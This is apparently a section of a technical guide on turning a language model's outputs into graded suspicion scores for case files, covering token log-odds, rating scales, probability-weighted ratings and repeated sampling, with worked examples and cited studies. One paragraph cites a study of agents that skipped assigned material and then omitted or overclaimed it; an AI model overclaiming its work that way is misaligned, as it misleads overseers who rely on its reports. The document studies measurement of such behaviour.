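Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may already have ended with "so this is a concealed related-party payment" by the time the model writes "Answer:". The next token then mostly repeats that conclusion, so its probability is close to 1 even if the case was borderline.

The uncertainty is now in which chain of reasoning the model happens to write. If r stands for one possible chain, then

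P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes | r),

where the sum runs over all the chains the model could write. Suppose 70% of the chains for a file conclude that there was wrongdoing, and that the verdict then follows the chain with a probability of 0.999. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.70, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. But a single run never gives 0.85. It gives +6.9 with a probability of 70% and −6.9 with a probability of 30%. Averaging over repeated runs recovers the 0.70, at the price of many more calls to the model.

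*TERMINATOR* (2026), a paper on stopping models once they have reasoned enough, measured a model's certainty at each step of its reasoning, meaning how concentrated its probabilities were on a few tokens. The paper aligned many reasoning chains at the point where the final answer first appeared, before the formal verdict. Certainty consistently spiked at that point and showed no common pattern elsewhere.

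A score can also use the token probabilities of the whole response. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested this on mathematics questions. Average token probabilities tended to rise over the course of responses that ended in a correct answer and fall over those that ended in a wrong one. Scores based on the whole response matched the models' accuracy better than scores based on the answer alone, although the difference was within the margin of error in some settings.

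The geometric mean often worked better than the ordinary average, probably because a single doubtful step lowers it more. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.73. But whole-chain scores measure confidence in the answer, so a tester would have to reverse them for every "no" to use them as suspicion scores. They also have the same wording problem as whole-answer probabilities, but over hundreds of tokens instead of three.

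The closest evidence on detecting wrongdoing comes from *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), which tested how well models detect unsafe content and false statements. It found that reasoning made the models more accurate overall but could lower the hit rate at critical thresholds. Its measures include the hit rate at false-alarm rates of 1% and 3%, the range that matters most to an investigator with little time. Saturation could produce this pattern, since a model that assigns near-certain probabilities to all its verdicts will give its false accusations some of its highest scores.

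A tester can also switch the reasoning off. Laubrock did this by giving each reasoning model an empty block in place of its reasoning, so that the next word was the answer. This makes the log-odds informative again, but they now describe the model answering without reasoning. An investigator who uses the same model with reasoning may get different verdicts and a different ROC curve.

### Which models return log-probabilities

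Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the full list of probabilities. With commercial models, access depends on the provider, and published accounts conflict about OpenAI. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon Bedrock among the interfaces that return no log-probabilities. Sun and colleagues report that seven of their nine models didn't provide them, but one of the two that did was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

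Support for log-probabilities varies among OpenAI's models. OpenAI's reference for its Responses interface includes an option for requesting them, but according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support them. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, released in November, doesn't mention them.

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum give more detail, though they are only users' reports. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posts a request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1-nano, which Sun and colleagues had counted among the models without access, and confirms that it works. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that a request for the top 20 succeeded on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4-mini. Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, received log-probabilities until he required the answer to follow a fixed data format, after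 which the list came back empty. It is therefore safer to run a short test with the exact settings than to rely on a general statement about a provider.

Reasoning that can't be turned off is a separate obstacle. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, users can't turn it off for that model or GPT-6.1 Sol, but can for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A tester using GPT-6 Astra therefore can't read the probability of "yes" or make the model answer without reasoning first, and can get a graded score only from ratings or repeated runs.

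## Ratings on a scale

To give a rating, the model only has to write a number, so a tester can get one from any model, including those that return no token probabilities or always reason first. But models tend to use only a few of the numbers on the scale, which limits the choice of thresholds.

### One threshold for each boundary

Suppose a prompt asks for a rating from 1 (certainly innocent) to 5 (certainly wrongdoing), and the model's evidence follows the distributions of the running example. The model writes 1 when the evidence is below 0, 2 when it is between 0 and 0.75, 3 between 0.75 and 1.5, 4 between 1.5 and 2.25, and 5 above 2.25.

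| Rating | Share of guilty files | Share of innocent files | H when flagging this rating and above | F when flagging this rating and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.4% | 1.2% | 0.274 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 22.6% | 5.5% | 0.500 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 22.6% | 16.0% | 0.726 | 0.227 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 27.3% | 0.885 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 11.5% | 50.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An investigator who opens only the files rated 5 catches 27.4% of the wrongdoing. Opening the 4s as well raises the hit rate to 50.0% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%. Each boundary between neighbouring ratings is a threshold, so five ratings give four points on the ROC curve, plus the corner where the investigator opens every file.

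The number of points on the curve depends on how many different ratings the model uses. If it never wrote 3, "3 or more" and "4 or more" would flag the same files, and the curve would lose a point. A 0–100 scale allows 100 thresholds, but a model that only writes 10, 85 and 95 provides two.

The boundaries don't have to be evenly spaced. If the model gave a 5 only for evidence above 3, the strictest point would move down and to the left but stay on the same underlying curve. A prompt that makes the model stricter has the same effect, provided it moves the boundaries equally for every file.

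Like rounded log-odds, a short scale can leave an investigator without a usable threshold. For example, if the investigator can accept false alarms on at most 1% of innocent files, opening only the files with the top rating of 5 can still exceed that limit.

### Labels, descriptions and examples

The person writing the prompt has to choose how many points the scale has, how to label its ends, whether to describe the points in between, and whether to ask the model for an explanation before the rating.

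The end labels determine what the number means. "0 = no confidence, 100 = complete confidence" is unsuitable for suspicion, because a 0 could mean either innocence or uncertainty. "0 = certainly innocent, 100 = certainly wrongdoing" avoids this by putting uncertainty in the middle. Labels for the points in between can also change what the scale measures. If 3 means "minor breach" and 5 means "major fraud", the model is rating severity. Labels that describe the strength of the evidence would be safer, such as "4 = wrongdoing is likely, but the file leaves room for an innocent explanation".

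*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these choices on company documents. GPT-4o-mini used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate what 1,416 European companies had reported about their emissions targets. The disclosure organization CDP had put 147 of the companies on its "A-List" of environmental leaders, and the study measured how well the ratings separated these from the rest.

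One of their measures was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. On an ROC curve, this is the largest value of H − F at any threshold, which is about 0.50 for the running example.

| Prompt | Largest H − F |
|---|---|
| No example | 0.417 |
| No example, scale points described | 0.386 |
| One example | 0.441 |
| One example, scale points described | 0.441 |
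| One example, short explanation before the rating | 0.394 |
| Two examples | 0.460 |
| Two examples, scale points described | 0.443 |

Describing the scale points never improved the separation, although it moved ratings away from 3 and towards 2 and 4. Showing the model one report that deserved a 5 helped a little, but asking for an explanation of up to 40 words before the rating made the separation worse. These differences are small, and with 147 A-List companies, the hit rate alone can have a standard error of about 0.04. Some of that error cancels when prompts are compared, because the model rated the same companies with each one. The A-List also depends on dozens of other questions, so even a perfect reader of these reports couldn't separate the two groups completely.

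Examples could be riskier in a prompt about wrongdoing. If the only example of a 5 is a concealed payment to a relative, the model might also give higher ratings to approved payments to relatives. Adding an approved payment to a relative as an example of a low rating would at least point the model to whether the payment was concealed or approved.

### Round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer 3,136 questions on exam subjects, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. These are type-2 ratings, but they show how models use a numerical scale.

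The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers, and 89% to 97% of its answers were multiples of five. GPT-5.2 answered 95 most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 for 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

Even on a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the models' ratings were multiples of five. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models didn't spread their ratings across the range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1% of it, or just over one point. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the ratings were clearly outside the permitted range.

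Dai and Wang suggest that the models favour round numbers because these are common in their training text. Token probabilities fit this explanation. When two of the open models were about to write a rating from 0 to 100, multiples of five received 92% and 94% of the probability shared by the five most likely tokens.

Suspicion ratings would probably cluster too, but perhaps at both ends of the scale, since a confident "innocent" verdict belongs near 0. A tester can check this by counting how often each number occurs before drawing a curve. Asking for a whole number also helps. In Dai and Wang's pilot runs, about 8% of responses gave decimals or ranges such as "85–90" when the prompt left out that instruction.

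### The case for a 0–20 scale

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They compared scales of five lengths on seven models, and sensitivity was highest on the 0–20 scale for every model. Sensitivity averaged 1.59 on that scale, compared with 1.51 on the 0–100 scale.

Their measure of sensitivity makes this result hard to interpret. They call it meta-d′, but their formula is z(H) − z(F) at a single cut, where H is the share of correct answers with confidence above the cut and F is the share of incorrect answers above it. They divide each rating by the length of its scale and use a cut of 0.9 or 0.95. They don't say which cut produced the main results.

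The same cut includes different ratings on different scales. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 is above 0.9, because a 4 becomes 0.8. On the 0–20 scale, 19 and 20 are above 0.9, but only 20 is above 0.95. A shared cut therefore compares the five scales at different points on their ROC curves. The difference z(H) − z(F) can change along a single curve even when discrimination stays the same, as in the first table of the running example.

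A calculation shows how much this could matter. Let correct answers take the place of guilty files in the running example and incorrect answers the place of innocent ones. Treat the evidence as log-odds, convert it to a probability, and round that probability to the nearest step on each scale. The underlying confidence is then identical on all five scales. These are the results with a cut of 0.95, next to Dai and Wang's averages:

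| Scale | Ratings above 0.9 | Ratings above 0.95 | Sensitivity reported by Dai and Wang | Sensitivity from identical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 | 1.45 | 1.79 |
| 0–20 | 19–20 | 20 | 1.59 | 1.93 |
| 0–50 | 46–50 | 48–50 | 1.49 | 1.79 |
| 0–100 | 91–100 | 96–100 | 1.51 | 1.81 |

The 0–20 scale is also best in the last column and the 0–5 scale is worst, although the scales differ only in rounding. A probability of 0.90 is enough for a 5 on the 0–5 scale, but a 20 on the 0–20 scale requires 0.975. With a slope of 0.8, a stricter cut gives a higher z(H) − z(F). If the cut is 0.9 instead, the 0–10 scale has the highest value, 1.79, and the 0–20 scale falls to 1.70.

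The measure can produce the reported pattern when no scale is better than another, so the pattern isn't good evidence that one is. The advantage of the 0–20 scale may still not be an artefact, because real models don't round so neatly, and with a slope above 1 a stricter cut would lower the result. The advantage persisted at three temperatures and with two alternative prompts, but those checks used the same kind of measure.

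AUC values for each scale would be a better test because they don't depend on a single cutoff. Dai and Wang report them only for the 0–100 scale, where they range from 0.74 to 0.88.

The 0–20 scale seems to spread the ratings out more than the 0–100 scale. On the exam questions, the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings was 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale, equivalent to about three equally common ratings, and 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, equivalent to about seven. More evenly used ratings would give an investigator more useful thresholds, whether or not they ranked the files better.

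### What longer scales add

Studies that use models to judge chatbot answers give more direct evidence about how ratings order items. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 questions with two answers each, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve judge models rated every answer separately, once on a 1–5 scale and once on a 1–10 scale.

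The ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most answers looked good when the judge saw each one alone. Averaged over the judges, the two answers tied in 53% of comparisons on the 1–5 scale and 36% on the 1–10 scale.

The longer scale broke ties, but mostly without adding much information. Girrbach and colleagues report how often the preferred answer scored higher than the other, and how often it scored at least as high. Averaging the two figures counts each tie as half correct, as the AUC does. By that measure, the longer scale improved the judges' accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Llama 3 70B gained 3.4 points, but five of the twelve judges got slightly worse.

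Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a 9-point rating scale with a 99-point one. They used pairs of chatbot answers and counted each tie as half correct. When GPT-4o gave its most likely rating without reasoning first, its accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 84.0% with 9 points to 81.7% with 99, and its ties rose from 17% to 20%. Llama-3.1-8B had fewer ties on the longer scale, but its accuracy barely changed.

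Asking for more decimals can be even worse. Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimal places in six combinations of model and questions, and the ranking got worse in all six. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.936 to 0.580, no better than random scores would get.

These results suggest that a tester should choose a scale with enough points for the thresholds the investigator needs, but shouldn't expect additional points to improve the AUC. The results all come from judging chatbot answers or from ordinary question answering, so it would be sensible to check them with a pilot run on matched wrongdoing files.

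### How many thresholds a single rating provides

Sun and colleagues measured how many different scores models produce. They tested 25 combinations of model and question set, asking the model to state its confidence once for each case. Each combination produced between 1 and 13 different scores ("acceptance levels"), with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of the cases shared the most common score.

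An acceptance level isn't the same as a suspicion score. Sun and colleagues were studying systems that decide clear cases automatically and send the rest to a person. Such a system accepts a confident "no" as readily as a confident "yes", so its threshold applies to

q = max(s, 1 − s),

where s is the probability of "yes". An investigator looking for wrongdoing sets a threshold on s itself.

Suppose a model's scores are always 0.05, 0.15, 0.85 or 0.95. These give only two values of q, 0.85 and 0.95, because 0.05 becomes 0.95 and 0.15 becomes 0.85. As suspicion scores, they remain four values with three boundaries between them. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini's four class probabilities were similarly reduced to two acceptance levels.

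Each acceptance level can correspond to at most two suspicion scores, one on each side of 0.5. A model with 6 levels therefore has between 6 and 12 suspicion scores, with 5 to 11 boundaries between them. The scale can be finer than the number of levels suggests, but it is still coarse. If 40 files score 0.95 and the next 300 all score 0.85, an investigator with time for 100 files has no principled way to choose the remaining 60 from those 300.

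Sun and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked cases well, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) against the hit rate. But their method appears to overstate this area when many scores are tied. GPT-5-nano gave nearly constant confidence, which can't rank cases, yet its areas on the three question sets were 0.812, 0.830 and 0.811.

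Those values match what a constant score gets if a straight line joins the points on the precision-recall curve. Any threshold that flags one case flags them all, so precision there equals the share of positives. If that share is 0.622, a line from a precision of 1 down to 0.622 encloses an area of (1 + 0.622)/2 = 0.811. On the rescaled version of the measure, the constant score gets 0.50 instead of 0. The stronger models had areas well above this, but the published figures may overstate how well coarse scores in general ranked cases. An ROC curve doesn't have this problem, since a constant score has an AUC of 0.5.

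Adding random noise to tied ratings would separate them, but in an arbitrary order. When Sun and colleagues tried it, the share of cases that a system could safely decide automatically stayed the same in 17 of 18 combinations.

Asking ten different questions about each case and combining the answers with a logistic regression fitted to labelled cases produced many more levels. With ten narrower questions, the median number of levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest tie shrank to 3% of cases. The combined score ranked cases better than a single stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations, or in 9 when the ten questions were rewordings of the original. The precision-recall measure may have favoured the coarser score in this comparison.

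The regression matters because a yes can count towards innocence on one question ("Did the board approve the contract?") and towards guilt on another ("Did the director leave it off the form?"), so a plain average would cancel useful evidence. In one of Sun and colleagues' question sets, plain averaging gave a mean precision-recall area of 0.462, below what random scores would get, while fitted weights raised it to 0.912. The method needs ten calls per file and files with known labels.

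### Probability-weighted ratings

If the model returns token probabilities, a single call can give a much finer score than the rating itself. Write p(k) for the probability that the model gives to rating k at the point where it is about to write the number. The *probability-weighted rating* is

R = Σ k × p(k) / Σ p(k),

where both sums run over every rating on the scale.

Suppose the two versions of the contract with the director's sister both get a 4, with these invented probabilities:

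| File | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Written rating | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed contract | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.18 |
| Approved contract | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.42 |

For the concealed contract, the weighted rating R is 2 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.18. The two contracts have the same written rating, but the model's second most likely rating was 5 for the concealed contract and 3 for the approved one, and the weighted ratings reflect that difference.

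Dividing by Σ p(k) matters when some of the probability goes to tokens other than the ratings, such as an opening word. Girrbach and colleagues leave this step out. If a model gave the concealed contract the same relative probabilities but put 20% of the total on other words, its score without the division would fall from 4.18 to 3.34, below the approved contract's score. Two-digit ratings can also cause errors. If the model's tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0", the probability of starting to write 10 looks like support for a rating of 1.

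Weighting also makes the spacing of the numbers matter. Changing the top category from 5 to 10 does not affect the ROC curve for written ratings, but it can change the curve for weighted ones. Suppose the model gives one file a 3 with certainty and another a 1 or a 5 with equal probability. Both have R = 3. If the top category were 10 instead of 5, the second file would have R = 5.5 and rank above the first.

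### Do weighted ratings rank cases better?

Wang and colleagues compared the weighted rating with the most likely one in 120 combinations of judge model, test and prompt, including some in which the judge was shown both answers at once. The weighted rating was more accurate in 92 of them. When judges rated each answer separately on a 9-point scale without reasoning, using the weighted rating raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

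Nearly all of that improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the weighted rating favoured the right answer 72% of the time. Since a tie counts as half a correct answer, breaking the ties added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

These comparisons pair answers to the same question, such as a concealed contract and its approved counterpart, so the AUC over a mixed set of cases might improve by a different amount.

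Girrbach and colleagues found that weighting helped most of their judges. Average accuracy over ten tests that compared two answers rose from 0.74 to 0.80 for Phi-4, from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.78 to 0.82 for Selene-1, but fell from 0.74 to 0.64 for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, didn't reply with a bare number when prompted to, so weighting didn't work. Its written ratings had an accuracy of 0.66.

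Qwen3 14B did much better when asked whether an answer was good, reaching an accuracy of 0.78 with the probability of "yes" as the score. For Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1, the weighted rating beat the probability of "yes" by 4 to 8 percentage points. The better way to use token probabilities therefore depends on the model.

In the climate study, Chuang and colleagues also found that weighting improved their results, even though most weighted ratings stayed close to whole numbers because GPT-4o-mini usually put nearly all its probability on one rating. A tester should therefore store these scores at full precision, as with log-odds.

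Asking the model to write out its probabilities is a poor substitute for using the token probabilities. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini grade 96,800 journal articles on the four-point scale of the UK's national research assessment. Weighting the grades by token probabilities slightly raised their correlation with the average quality score of each article's department. When they instead asked for a table with a percentage for each grade, the correlation fell substantially. A department's average is only a rough guide to an individual article's quality, but this limitation applies to both methods.

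### Reasoning narrows the spread

A weighted rating is useful only if the model leaves some probability on ratings other than its top choice. Wang and colleagues measured this spread as the standard deviation of the rating distribution, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, a short explanation before the rating caused the same saturation that reasoning causes in log-odds, reducing the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B.

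Explaining first affected accuracy differently depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted rating's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7% and the most likely rating's from 72.2% to 69.6%. For GPT-4o, the weighted rating's accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, and the most likely rating's rose by 1.1. Across all four judges and both ways of scoring answers, the weighted rating was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

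These judges wrote a brief explanation because the prompt asked for one. Models trained to reason at length might gain enough accuracy to make up for the lost spread in their scores, especially on long case files where the verdict depends on connecting several documents. A tester can have a model rate the same labelled files with and without reasoning, then compare the AUC and the hit rate at a false-alarm rate the investigator can accept.

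## Sampling frequencies

A tester can also run the model on the same file several times. If the model answers "yes" in k of n runs, the file's sampling frequency is k/n. This method needs only the written verdicts, but it takes n runs per file, and a second batch of runs may give a different score.

### A noisy copy of the token score

Take a model that answers without reasoning. At a temperature of 1, and with no limit on which tokens it may use, it picks its next token at random in proportion to the token probabilities. If the tester ignores runs that start with neither "yes" nor "no", each run is a coin toss that comes up "yes" with probability

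p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

The number of "yes" verdicts in n runs, k, follows a binomial distribution, so k/n has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability of a "yes" on a single run. A tester with access to log-probabilities can compute the suspicion log-odds from one call and apply the logistic function to get p. Repeated runs only estimate p, and the estimate k/n can take only n + 1 values. For ten runs, these are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

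Thelwall and Yang tested whether ChatGPT's research grades are sampled according to its token probabilities. They compared the probabilities from one run with the grades that ChatGPT gave the same article in other runs, and the two matched closely but not exactly. The probabilities themselves seem to change a little between runs. Across five identical requests about one article, the probability of the top grade varied between 8% and 18%.

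If sampling frequencies only reproduce the token score, they shouldn't rank cases better than it does. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared the two on factual questions with three small models. Confidence computed from the first token of one answer had an average AUC of 0.875 on one set of questions and 0.764 on another, while agreement among ten sampled answers had 0.839 and 0.748. These are type-2 values for short free-form answers, so they support the account only indirectly.

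### What ten runs can distinguish

The concealed and approved contracts with the director's sister had average log-odds equivalent to probabilities of 0.64 and 0.24. Two blatant files have "yes" probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99, and the token score always orders them correctly. Their log-odds are 6.91 and 4.60, so they are further apart in log-odds than the contracts are.

In ten runs, however, the blatant 0.999 file gets ten "yes" verdicts with probability 0.999¹⁰ = 0.990, and the blatant 0.99 file does so with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904. Across all possible counts, the 0.999 file scores higher 9.5% of the time, lower 0.9% of the time, and ties 89.6% of the time. If ties count as half, ranking the files by their frequency of "yes" verdicts gives the correct order only 0.095 + 0.448 = 54% of the time.

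The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of runs. Its last column gives the AUC in the running example, with the evidence treated as log-odds.

| Runs | Possible scores | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Contracts in the right order | Blatant files in the right order | AUC in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 70% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 88% | 52% | 0.73 |
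| 10 | 11 | 0.16 | 97% | 54% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.05 | over 99% | 78% | 0.82 |
| Token score | | | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |

The share of "yes" verdicts in ten runs has an AUC fairly close to the token score's, but it performs badly where false alarms have to be rare. The strictest possible threshold, ten "yes" verdicts out of ten, flags 23% of the guilty files and 2.9% of the innocent ones, so an investigator who can accept only 1% false alarms has no usable threshold. At the same 2.9% false-alarm rate, the token score would catch 38% of the guilty files.

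The running example is also favorable to frequencies, because few of its files have probabilities near 0 or 1. If every log-odds were a hundred times larger, the token score's ROC curve would stay the same, but almost every file's verdict would be the same in every run. The frequency would then be hardly more informative than a single verdict with the criterion at 0, which has a hit rate of 0.885 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5. Even with a hundred runs, its AUC would be only about (1 + 0.885 − 0.5)/2 = 0.69.

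Some real judges give nearly the same verdict every time they are sampled. The example closest to a judgment of wrongdoing comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of 774 agents that had skipped some of the material they were supposed to cover, and decided whether each agent had admitted the gap, omitted it or explicitly overclaimed. It judged each record eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of records. A single run matched the majority verdict 97.7% of the time, which is useful to someone who wants a dependable verdict. But if the share of "overclaim" verdicts were used as a suspicion score, it would be exactly 0 or 1 for at least nine in ten records.

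A small model's results on quiz-style questions can be nearly as lopsided. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 questions ten times each, getting 48.2% of them right every time and 36.5% wrong every time.

### Averaging over lines of reasoning

When the model reasons before answering, most of the uncertainty is in which chain of reasoning it writes, so the frequency of "yes" across samples estimates the share of chains that end in "yes".

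Suppose 70% of the reasoning chains for one file conclude that there was wrongdoing, compared with 30% for another. With one run per file, the final token is a confident "yes" or a confident "no", and ranking the two files by its score gives the correct order 70% of the time if near-identical scores count as ties. With ten runs per file, ranking them by the frequency of "yes" gives the correct order about 97% of the time.

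Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues observed this concentration in models that compared translations and chatbot answers (*Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Once a model had written its reasoning, its verdict was almost settled, and weighting the votes by their probabilities added little to a plain count. Merdjanovska and colleagues likewise found that frequencies over four runs separated correct labels from incorrect ones less well than token probabilities did when models gave no reasoning, but better when they reasoned first.

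Letting the model deliberate doesn't guarantee a better score, though. Thelwall and Yang compared a standard prompt, which let ChatGPT discuss an article before grading it, with one that asked for the grade alone. Grades from the second prompt, weighted by token probabilities, had the highest correlation with departmental quality in 24 of 34 fields, and those 24 fields contained 98% of the articles. The overclaiming judge was also almost always unanimous, even though it ran at a high setting.

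### Temperature and top-p

When a model answers without reasoning, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T before the model picks its token. At a temperature of 2, the blatant files' probabilities fall from 0.999 and 0.99 to 0.969 and 0.909. The files then tie less often, so the chance that ten runs order them correctly rises from 54% to 69%. But the contracts' probabilities move from 0.64 and 0.24 to 0.57 and 0.36, and the chance of ordering them correctly falls from 97% to 83%. A higher temperature therefore makes saturated files easier to rank but borderline files harder. It also makes words other than "yes" and "no" more likely, unless the tester restricts the answer to those two.

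At a temperature of 0, the model always picks its most likely token, so in theory every frequency is 0 or 1, but in practice some verdicts still change between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models repeatedly choose the better of two chatbot answers. At a temperature of 1, the verdict differed from the model's majority verdict in 13.3% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At 0, these rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to numerical and batching effects on the provider's servers. The main experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and if the temperature test did the same, a preference for the first answer could have caused some of the changes.

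Top-p sampling causes a different problem because it keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a set share of the probability. With top-p at 0.95, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.96 can never answer "no". Every file above 0.95, including both blatant files, gets a frequency of exactly 1, and more runs won't separate them. A tester who wants the frequency to estimate p should set top-p to 1 and check that no other setting limits the available tokens.

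When the model reasons first, both settings also affect which chains it writes, so these simple formulas no longer apply.

### Changing the prompt between runs

A tester can also vary the prompt from run to run. The easiest change to justify is swapping the order of the options. When only "yes" and "no" are counted, the concealed contract has a "yes" probability of 0.745 with "yes" listed first and 0.511 with "no" listed first. Using each order in half the runs favors neither, and the frequency of "yes" then approaches 0.63.

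Dadkhahi and colleagues had good reason to split their runs this way. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose between two translations that human raters considered equally good, it picked the first 385 times and the second 287 times. Labels can also bias the choice. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) used the letters A and B for "true" and "false", and assigned them at random because swapping them greatly changed the probability of the same answer. Randomizing the labels, like randomizing the order, leaves the bias in each file's own score.

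Rewording the question is riskier, because it may slightly change the meaning. Sun and colleagues queried their models with ten paraphrases at a temperature of 0, so nearly all the variation in their scores came from wording. On one set of questions, an unweighted average over the paraphrases gave a mean precision-recall area of 0.587, compared with 0.945 when a regression weighted the paraphrases using labelled cases. In Yagubyan's study, a reworded prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons, though some of those majorities were already narrow.

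Variation between runs and variation between wordings can produce the same score. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.6 under every wording will score about 6 out of 10, and so will a model that always answers "yes" under six of ten wordings and always "no" under the other four. The first model's score reflects uncertainty about the file, while the second's reflects sensitivity to something in the question. Distinguishing the two requires a record of which wording produced each verdict.

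More runs reduce the two kinds of variation at different rates. With m wordings and r runs of each, the variance of the overall frequency is

τ²/m + v/(mr),

where τ² is the variance of p between wordings and v is the average of p(1 − p) within them. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 depending on the wording, so that τ² is 0.06 and v is 0.18. Thirty runs of one randomly chosen wording give a standard error of 0.26, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Three runs of each of ten wordings cost the same and give 0.11.

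To rank files, the tester should use the same wordings in the same proportions for every file. A wording that raises all the scores equally then doesn't change the order.

### Repeated ratings

A tester can average repeated ratings instead of counting verdicts. If the model answers without reasoning, at a temperature of 1 and with unrestricted sampling, the mean approaches the probability-weighted rating as the number of runs grows. With the invented probabilities given earlier and one rating per contract on the 1–5 scale, the concealed contract gets the higher rating 74% of the time, counting ties as half. With the mean of five ratings per contract, this rises to about 94%. That mean can take 21 values, while the frequency from five yes-or-no runs can take only six.

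Averaging spreads real ratings out, unless the model writes the same number, such as 95, every time. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-32B, the five most common values covered 92% of single confidence ratings but only 45% of the means of four ratings.

Yagubyan also measured the noise in single ratings. When the two models rated the same answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, their ratings varied with a typical standard deviation of 0.60 points. This run-to-run noise made up about 45% of the total variance. The share was this large partly because nearly all the answers were good. For GPT-4o-mini, stable differences between answers accounted for 58% of the variance. Averaging five ratings would raise this to 87% if the noise is independent across runs.

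### How many runs a case needs

The answer depends on which differences the score has to detect. Using the normal approximation, ordering two files correctly about 95% of the time requires roughly

n = 2.7 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each. That is about 7 for the two contracts, 360 for the blatant files, and 540 for two borderline files with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55.

Reaching a stable verdict usually takes far fewer runs. Yagubyan's models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. One run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, three runs reached about 90%, and eleven reached 95%. The 14 pairs with the steadiest verdicts needed only three runs for 95%. The other 15 pairs needed 15 runs for 90%, and even 50 runs weren't enough for 95%. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so ordinary files might need fewer runs, but benign files that resemble suspicious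 ones could be just as hard to judge.

A majority verdict also discards most of the information in the runs. It treats 6 votes out of 10 the same as 10 out of 10, and gives only one point on the ROC curve. Dadkhahi and colleagues compared majority voting with a method that used the full vote counts. Increasing the number of runs from 4 to 12 lowered their method's average error over eight tasks from 0.386 to 0.361, but raised that of majority voting from 0.452 to 0.465. They had fitted their method to labelled examples, which probably explains part of its lead.

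Beyond some point, extra runs only measure the model's mistakes more precisely. In the running example, the AUC can't exceed 0.826 however many times the tester runs the model, because some innocent files have higher "yes" probabilities than some guilty ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures how strongly errors correlate within a jury, both when one model votes several times and when different models vote.

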